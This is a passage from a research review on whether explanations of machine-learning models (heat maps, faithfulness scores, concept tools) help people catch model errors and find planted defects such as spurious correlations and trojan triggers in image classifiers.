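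Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model's answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, so explanations were not purely persuasive and raised overall accuracy by about 3 points. Sources helped more, raising agreement with right answers and cutting agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

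Some explanations also contradicted themselves. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Kim and colleagues found less overreliance when an explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. This supports the verification account, since a reader could check the answer by comparing two numbers. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the responses were short and needed no special knowledge. Readers would probably notice fewer contradictions in a long technical answer.

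Explanations that only restate the facts of a case give people no new way to check the model's prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a threshold. Everyone saw the facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Three quarters also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

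The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they led people to follow the model more often (p = 0.03), both when it was right and when it was wrong. Marusich and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but they found no measurable drop.

Explanations that argue against an answer as well as for it might encourage people to think more critically. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and half of the model's answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants. The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that participants accepted, calculated from the paper's reported precision and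 recall.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Showing people the full reasoning increased their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, which doesn't support Palod and colleagues' description of it as persuasive but not informative. People were also equally accurate, at 60.4%, with the full reasoning and with arguments on both sides, yet the paper concludes that only arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about a hundred judgements, so chance could easily produce differences of ten points.

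The two-sided format may still be worth pursuing, since people accepted wrong answers least often when they used it. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea with far more people. They explained the model's second choice as well as its first, and found no significant improvement in overall accuracy.

### Satisfaction and trust as criteria

Developers often ask users whether they are satisfied with an explanation or trust the system more because of it. These ratings have been poor predictors of whether an explanation helps users catch the system's errors.

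In the food experiment, 65% of participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version, although they caught more errors with photographs. Preferences also depended on the task, as 62% of the group that only had to predict the AI's decisions preferred the photographs.

Other ratings varied little with the quality of the explanation. Participants in the age experiment rated how understandable and reasonable the heat maps were, and gave the random maps 4.7 out of 7 and the genuine ones 5.4. In the beer experiment, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by a researcher, against 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence, but accuracy did not differ significantly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found a similar gap. Explanations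 made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested their understanding.

Explanations can also lead people to trust a model that doesn't deserve it, so choosing explanations by how much trust they produce can favor misleading ones. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when shown misleading explanations as when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias.

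Most of these experiments compared only a few kinds of explanation, too few to estimate how strongly ratings and performance correlate, so they don't show that popular explanations are always worse. But a developer who wants errors caught should measure the difference between how often reviewers accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues' results show how much the choice of measure can matter. People rated explanations without sources at 5.5 out of 7 for how well they justified the answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They rated sources without explanations at 4.5 for right answers and 3.9 for wrong ones. A developer choosing between the two by these ratings would pick explanations. But when people saw only explanations, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, while with only sources they agreed more often with right answers.

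## Do computed scores predict how much an explanation helps people?

Most researchers compare explanation methods by computed scores, which are usually meant to measure faithfulness. If methods with higher faithfulness scores also helped people more, a developer could choose a method without recruiting people to test it. The few studies that have checked found mostly weak links between a method's score and how much it helped people. Different faithfulness scores also often rank the same explanations differently.

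### Scoring faithfulness by deletion

Most faithfulness scores measure how far a model's output falls when the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest are removed. A deletion curve tracks the probability a classifier assigns to its original answer as features are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. A faster fall counts as more faithful. An insertion curve starts from a blurred image and tracks the same probability as pixels are restored, again starting with the highest-ranked, and a faster rise counts as more faithful.

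One common summary of a deletion curve is the average drop after removing the top 0, 1, 2 and so on up to K features:

average drop = [1 / (K + 1)] × Σₖ [ s(x) − s(x without its top k features) ].

Two other scores use a fixed set of highlighted features, R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the features the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because keeping only those features should preserve the answer.

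Suppose a classifier gives the review "Martin is hilarious and charming but the plot is thin" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two explanations rank the review's words differently.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Top two words | "hilarious", "charming" | "Martin", "hilarious" |
| Probability without the top word | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Probability without either word | 0.30 | 0.58 |
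| Probability with only those two words | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Average drop (K = 2) | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Removing explanation A's two words changes the classifier's answer from positive to negative. The average drop for A is (0 + 0.30 + 0.60)/3 = 0.30. A does better on all three scores.

Dong Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, counted how many words had to be deleted before a classifier changed its answer. A neural network that judged film reviews changed its answer after 68% of the words were deleted in random order, but after only 6.6% were deleted in the order given by LIME, the weighted-sum method. The figure was 6.4% for two other methods. Deletion scores can therefore easily distinguish these methods from random highlighting, but they differ little among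 the methods.

### What deletion does to the input

Deleting words from a review can leave text no reviewer would write, such as "Martin is and but the plot is thin". The classifier learned from whole reviews, and nothing in its training determined how it should respond to fragments. Its output may fall because the evidence is gone or because the input is strange. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to axioms. Some deletions produce even stranger inputs. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) deletes a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero, and blacking out pixels in a photograph adds edges that weren't in the original.

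One remedy is to retrain the classifier on inputs with gaps after each round of deletion. But the retrained classifier is a different model, and it may rely on features that the original did not use. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) also note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a deletion score favours explanation methods that internally use the same filler as the test. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black reference image has an advantage when the test paints pixels black.

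Deletion scores also depend on how confident the classifier was to begin with. On film reviews, Dong Nguyen found correlations of 0.81 to 0.93 between the network's confidence and the share of words that each genuine method had to delete. This affects comparisons of scores across models or datasets, but not comparisons of methods on the same inputs.

### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed its heat maps. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change when that learning is gone. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

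Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Such maps can't help a developer find what is wrong with the weights.

After several layers had been randomized, Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which keeps the input image visible. But the signs of the attributions, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were soon unrelated to the original signs. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

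Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model. A program that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would also pass, because changing the weights would change the speckles. Adebayo and colleagues therefore offer the test as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks.

Whether a method fails the test may also depend on the images. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, maps of a trained and an untrained network might both pick out the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed, as did the plain gradient, so the test gave no reason to prefer either one.

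### How faithfulness scores contradict each other

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, three common scores, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the average squared error when each attribution is used to predict how much the output will change, so lower is better.

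Their proof uses a model with four features, each either present or absent. These are the outputs it needs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but feature 1 | 8 |
| All but feature 2 | 17 |
| All but feature 3 | 18 |
| All but feature 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 only | 1 |
| 2 and 3 only | 7 |
| 3 and 4 only | 6 |
| 1 and 4 only | 5 |

Removing the features one at a time lowers the output of 20 by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The next table gives the scores of three explanations of that output, with the best value in each column in bold. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are calculated from each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

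| Explanation | Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| E | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| F | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each of the three explanations is the most faithful by one score. Explanation D predicts every single-feature change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Explanation F has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which again give an output of 1.

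The conflict arises because the features work in combination. If the model added up a separate contribution from each feature, which neural networks rarely do, D would do best on all three scores.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of important features has no definite meaning until someone decides how to read it, so they don't conclude that two of the scores must be wrong. American lenders, for example, must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Such a notice could mean that the rejection depended on those reasons, which the comprehensiveness score tests, or that those reasons were enough for a rejection, which the sufficiency score tests. They think the purpose of the notice should determine which score to use.

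Scores can conflict in practice as well as in theory. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reports that, in the M4 benchmark, widely used faithfulness scores for feature attributions correlated only weakly with each other and could rank methods in contradictory ways. When two scores rank a pair of methods differently, at most one ranking can match which method helps people more on a given task.

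Mayne and colleagues avoid deletion by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This definition brings faithfulness closer to usefulness, but largely by equating it with simulatability. It also fits poorly with their own finding that explanations written by another model help almost as much, since those explanations can't report the first model's reasoning.

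### Testing the scores against people

The most favourable evidence comes from Dong Nguyen's experiment with text. People saw a film review or a newsgroup post with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and guessed how a neural network had classified it. On the newsgroup posts alone, 406 people made 7,200 guesses. Deletion scores correlated moderately with how well people guessed. But one of the methods was random highlighting, which is easy to distinguish from real explanations on either measure, and a single very bad method can produce much of a correlation. The highlights were also visible while people guessed, so they could have worked out the answer just from words like "hilarious".

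Results for images are less encouraging. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Half saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other half saw dogs from 120 breeds. Some participants also saw a heat map from GradCAM or a second method, Extremal Perturbation.

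For each heat map, the researchers computed three scores for how well it overlapped with a box a person had drawn around the object. For GradCAM on ImageNet, these scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In the other three combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

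These results are evidence against choosing heat maps by how neatly they cover the object, but overlap with a box around the object is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful heat map would highlight the snow and miss the dog. The researchers also calculated the correlations only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, where people were accurate if they accepted its answer. The correlations therefore don't show whether the scores predict how well people catch errors.

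Colin and colleagues tested actual faithfulness scores, using six attribution methods and three tasks. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each task. Participants studied 15 images over three rounds, along with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heat maps. The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had studied heat maps by that of people who had not, and summarised the three rounds in one number, where 1 means the heat maps had no benefit.

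The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the image backgrounds. The second distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant benefit.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
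| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heat maps can help people. GradCAM raised people's average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 62% to 82%. But deletion scores did not predict which methods would help. Colin and colleagues describe the relationship as weak and perhaps negative, since some of the methods that scored as most faithful were among the least useful. Insertion scores and a third faithfulness score predicted usefulness no better.

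Six methods are too few to settle the question, because a correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. A moderate positive link could have gone undetected. The fox task adds little evidence, because no method helped people with it. However, usefulness varied with the task. The plain gradient was joint last on huskies and joint first on leaves. Across the six methods, the benefits on those two tasks correlate at only about 0.2, so no fixed ranking of methods could have predicted usefulness on both.

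Another computed score predicted the benefit to people better. Colin and colleagues suspected that a heat map fails when it shows people where to look but not what to look for, as when it highlights the ears of two similar foxes. They measured how alike the highlighted patches looked across the two classes. In their published figures, methods whose patches looked more alike helped people less, with a correlation across the six methods of about −0.97 for huskies and −0.6 for leaves. They chose this measure after seeing where heat maps had failed, so it needs testing on new tasks. Integrated Gradients also helped significantly with leaves even though its highlighted patches were as similar as any in the fox task, which is an exception to their suggestion that heat maps stop helping above some level of similarity.

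A smaller study also suggests that faithfulness scores don't predict how much an explanation helps people. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) used three attribution methods to decide which pixels of a face to reveal, and asked 62 people whether the face was happy or angry. Guided backpropagation consistently helped people most, and the plain gradient helped least. When the researchers gave the same partly hidden faces to the classifier, as a deletion test would, no method was clearly best.

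### Scores for counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations also have computed scores, such as how few features they change. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared seven of these scores with ratings from 167 people, who judged how accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying the explanations were. A single method produced all 85 explanations, which were about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

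Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven scores correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.307. It measures how much closer the invented case lies to real examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Within individual datasets, several scores correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms (−0.38 to −0.64), others correlated positively for obesity (0.37 to 0.52), and none correlated significantly for heart disease. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

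The direction of these links is also uncertain. The researchers conclude that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms and more extensive ones for obesity. But their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the negative correlations mean people preferred larger changes for mushrooms.

Combining the seven scores did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model. On average, each kind of model predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean rating every time.

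All of this concerns people's opinions of the explanations rather than how well they performed with them. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who rated explanations higher for explanatory power made smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.32. If a computed score correlated at 0.3 with ratings like these, and was related to performance only through them, its correlation with performance would be about 0.1 in size.

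### Is faithfulness necessary but not sufficient?

Defenders of faithfulness can reply that it was never meant to be sufficient. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, call it necessary but point out that a faithful explanation can be faithful to a flawed model and may still not be useful to its reader. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of all a network's weights, which is perfectly faithful, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

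The weak correlations would make sense if faithfulness were necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to help people. On a graph of methods with faithfulness on the horizontal axis and benefit to people on the vertical axis, unfaithful methods would all lie near zero benefit, while faithful ones would range from zero to large benefit. A researcher who compared only reasonably faithful methods would see just the right-hand side of the graph, where faithfulness and benefit might be unrelated.

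Testing the reply therefore requires some explanations that are clearly unfaithful. Colin and colleagues' experiment included one, a control map that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. It didn't help people on any of the three tasks, which fits the reply, at least for learning how a classifier behaves.

For judging single outputs, however, a heat map may help people even if it doesn't reflect how the model works. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a heat map from a program that finds the main object in a photograph without using any information from the classifier. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people with any of the three kinds of heat map were about 6 to 8 points more accurate than the classifier alone, compared with 4 points for people who saw only its confidence. So a map with no connection to the classifier seems to have helped a little, perhaps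 by drawing attention to the object. Guided backpropagation had failed the original randomisation test, but it also helped people read faces, another task that required knowing about the picture rather than the model.

Faithfulness is more plausibly necessary for debugging, where people do need to know about the model. A researcher could test this by taking a faithful method, corrupting its maps in steps while keeping their general appearance and the model's outputs the same, and measuring how many faults developers find at each step. She would have to choose the faithfulness measure in advance, since a map can score badly on one and well on another. If the benefit disappeared below some score, for several methods and models, that would support a minimum standard of faithfulness for debugging. A method that scored below the minimum and still reliably helped developers find faults would refute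 it.

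## Do explanations help people find defects they were not looking for?

A developer debugging a classifier has to judge the whole model, often without knowing what is wrong with it or whether anything is. A defect might come from mislabelled training data, a spurious correlation, or a trigger that someone planted. In most experiments, explanations helped people confirm defects they already suspected more than they helped them find defects they didn't suspect. But people who already suspect a defect can often test for it without an explanation.

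### Planting a defect

Ordinary tests often miss a spurious correlation because the test data contain it too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the well-known example of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's defects, so researchers can't count how many an explanation fails to reveal. Instead, they alter the training data to plant a defect, check that the trained classifier learned it, and test whether an explanation reveals it. They use a sound classifier as a control, because an explanation that makes every model look suspicious doesn't help people find defects.

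### Which bugs appear in a heat map

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on several kinds of bug. To create one of these bugs, a spurious correlation, they put every bird in the training images against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. On pictures with no animal, the resulting network could still tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time.

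The heat maps did give weight to the background, but each method's score depended on which ideal map the researchers compared it with. One ideal map weighted the whole background equally. The other weighted it according to the method's own map of the background without an animal. Two variants of the gradient scored lowest of the 15 methods against the first ideal (0.06 and 0.08, where 1 means identical) and highest against the second (0.89 and 0.98).

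Heat maps were of little use for finding mislabelled data. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and one with a wrong label. The maps looked much alike, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99. If both maps highlight the bird, a developer can't tell from them that the image was labelled "dog".

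Ranking training examples by their influence worked better. In a small test with 50 mislabelled images, Adebayo and colleagues ranked each training image by how much it influenced the network's answer for that same image. On average, they had to check 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image, compared with about 50% when checking in random order.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the classifier was ready to sell. They firmly rejected classifiers that got the breeds wrong, and mostly gave the wrong labels as their reason. A harder case was a classifier that had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees, because it could predict breeds correctly whenever the backgrounds matched. These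 are the average ratings:

| Heat map | Sound classifier | Classifier relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, people rated a defective classifier 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than a sound one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients maps. The researchers conclude that people failed to identify defective models using attributions, which is too negative about gradient and SmoothGrad maps. They had chosen all three methods partly because they did comparatively well on the randomisation test, so doing well on that test didn't ensure that a method would help people here. Every participant saw heat maps, so we don't know how people would have rated the classifiers without them.

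### Signals the developer doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help developers find a defect when they don't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. To make a network defective, they planted a signal in the training images of one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

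They confirmed each defect with a "spurious score", the share of images that moved into the class linked to a signal when that signal was added. They used only images that lacked the signal and that the network had not already put in that class. If 180 of 200 X-rays moved when a tag was added, the score would be 0.9. Defective networks had to score above 0.85 and sound ones below 0.1 for every signal.

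The researchers then tested three families of explanation: feature attribution, a concept-based method called TCAV, and methods that rank training examples by how much they influenced the network's error on a given image. To use TCAV, the developer supplies example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that distinguishes those images from others, then measures how much a shift in that direction would raise the score for a class.

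For attributions, they computed how similar various heat maps were. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag:

| Measure | Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Defective network's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal (low is good) | Defective and sound networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
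| False alarm (low is good) | Defective and sound networks' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting the tag when it was present, but worst on the other two measures. The same was true for the knee and dog images. A developer who chose a method by how well it highlights a known defect would therefore choose the one whose maps differ least between a network with the defect and one without it.

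The other three methods look more promising on the unknown-signal measure, but a low score there doesn't mean that a developer would notice anything. Two sound networks might produce different maps, and a developer with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with. Heat maps highlighted the tag somewhat even for networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network relies on it. When the signal was a blurred background, the known-signal scores for hand X-rays fell to between 0.13 and 0.21.

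TCAV revealed reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but when they tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between networks with and without the defect. Likewise, ranking training examples exposed the tag only if the developer started from a tagged image.

### Telling people what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers rather than the X-ray networks. Only one of the two groups learned beforehand that the classifiers might rely on spurious signals. Participants in both groups rated whether they would recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

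| Shown with the predictions | Not told: sound | Not told: defective | Told: sound | Told: defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the defective classifier, whichever kind of explanation they used. Of those who had been warned, only the ones using TCAV rejected it.

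The explanations did have some effect on people who had not been warned. Their median rating of the defective classifier fell from 4 to 3 with every kind of explanation, and with SmoothGrad and TCAV it was a point below their rating of the sound classifier. A neutral rating might be enough to make a careful team re-examine the classifier. Among people using TCAV, the warning lowered ratings of both classifiers by one point, so the gap between them did not widen. The warning may have made these people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the two classifiers apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

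### Data scientists using standard tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data. Five had SHAP charts. Six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can read the model directly.

The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Four participants noticed that fault, three noticed that two features held the same information, three questioned an arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one spotted duplicate job categories. Participants made only 11 of 44 possible detections, even though the researchers asked about each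 affected feature and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a detection.

One participant saw the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. All of them had an interpretability tool, so the study can't show whether they would have found more or fewer faults by looking through the data alone.

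Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists and other practitioners. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready or nearly ready for use. At most 6% could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts meant, and about half did not understand it at all.

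In the survey, people read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, with more confidence and less effort. But with the GAM charts they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and no less willing to deploy the model. This is weak evidence because the survey compared only two tools, each explaining a different model, but it doesn't support choosing a debugging tool by how easily people read its charts.

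### Finding a planted trigger

Explaining a model's outputs on existing images won't reveal a defect that none of those images trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tested tools that generate new images to provoke a chosen output. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Four were triggered by small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier answer "bullfrog", four by visual styles, such as wood grain, and four by ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada".

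The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch, which gave the methods a large advantage. Most still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did. In practice, a developer would also have to come across such an image. The researchers had put each patch in about 1 of every 3,000 training images, so someone browsing at random would need to look at about 2,080 images to have an even chance of seeing a particular patch.

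They then tested nine image-generating tools, two of them their own, with 1,000 people. Participants saw images that a tool had produced for the affected output and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did better than chance with the best tools, but they averaged no more than 50% correct with any tool, and no tool worked for the visual styles. Showing the output of all nine tools together gave the best result, though not by a significant margin.

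Even this task was easier than discovery. The researchers had already chosen the affected output, and the correct trigger was always among the options. A developer would have to generate images for all 1,000 of the classifier's outputs, notice an odd one, and work out what it showed. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so real bugs may be harder to find. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also warns that results from such evaluations might not transfer to real cases.

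### Confirming and discovering

A developer who suspects that an X-ray network relies on a hospital tag can test this by computing the network's spurious score, which requires only inputs and outputs. The score is also better evidence than a heat map, because heat maps highlighted the tag even in networks without this defect. Explanations are therefore most reliable for confirming suspected defects, which she can already do well without them.

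To discover a defect, she needs something to suggest the hypothesis. A data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study said of the tool's output, "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate." An explanation of an untagged film can be perfectly faithful and still contain no hint of the tag.

Experts have sometimes discovered defects by using explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues found a design flaw in a chemistry network from its attributions, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from a model's weights that it would overprice extra bathrooms. They had time to study a whole model, while participants in most of the experiments saw a few images or charts in a single sitting. The experiments therefore don't rule out that an expert with a week would discover more with explanations than without them. But a few successes aren't enough to show this, since we don't know how many defects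 other experts missed.

People also find defects without explanations. Lee and colleagues describe classifiers that were supposed to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but could often answer correctly after seeing only one of them. Researchers found such shortcuts by experimenting with the inputs.

AI agents can now do some of this experimenting. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes, which it could only query. Seven flaws each reversed the effect of one input, for example by making older patients appear safer. The language model found six of these in all three runs and missed the seventh every time. One of the flaws it found affected only 1% of patients. An audit script found all seven, so an explanation tool for this kind of model would have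 to find flaws that such a script misses.

### Recent tools and tests

Some recent tools separate finding a hypothesis from testing it. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training texts without their labels and propose patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. Each proposal comes with a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern, and later steps use edited texts to test whether the classifier relies on it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) groups the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations into concepts for people to review. The method reliably uncovered planted shortcuts, such as using laughter to detect applause. A reviewer still has to recognise that the classifier shouldn't rely on laughter, which may be harder when she doesn't know that a shortcut exists.

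Two user studies measured something easier than finding unexpected defects. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked the spurious concepts in image classifiers. They were told in the instructions that such classifiers rely on spurious correlations, with wolves and snow as an example, and that one list of concepts included some potentially spurious ones. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners whether they preferred a new tool for finding groups of errors to an older one. All four did, but their preference doesn't show that they would find more defects with it.

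### Which criteria reward discovery?

A defective model can even get a higher computed score than a sound one. One score for explanations that show influential training examples is the share of those examples that belong to the same class as the test image. Adebayo and colleagues found that this score rose when a network relied on a planted signal. It probably rose because all the training images with the signal belonged to one class, so the network treated them as alike. A developer using this score would have more confidence in the defective network than in the sound one.

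Completeness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, should in principle reward finding hidden defects, because they are part of that behaviour. But if researchers average it over typical inputs, a rare defect barely changes the score, as with simulation scores. Lee and colleagues propose that claims about a model should predict its failures, which would reward discovery more directly. Claims would get credit for naming inputs that turn out to cause errors, but not for describing ordinary behaviour well.

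The results for planted triggers suggest a related criterion: whether a tool produces inputs that change the model's output in unexpected ways. Three of the best tools came from research on attacking classifiers and search for images that cause mistakes. Searching for such images isn't sufficient, because TABOR, a tool designed to recover triggers, was among the worst. The tools that did better used an image generator or natural photographs, which may have made their results easier for people to recognise. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how often each generated image causes the classifier to make a mistake and how easily people can name what it shows, then checking whether the two measures together predict which triggers people find.

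## Do criteria for analysing a model's internals predict useful tools?

Explanations of a model's outputs rarely reveal a defect that nobody suspects. Tools that read a model's activations might do better, because they can list what the model represents before anyone has a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular example. Researchers judge SAEs by how accurately they rebuild activations, how sparse they are, and how well people or AI models can label their parts. So far, these scores have only weakly predicted how well SAEs do on practical tasks, where simpler tools have usually beaten them.

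### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation x, which is a list of numbers from one point in the model, and turns it into a much longer list h:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

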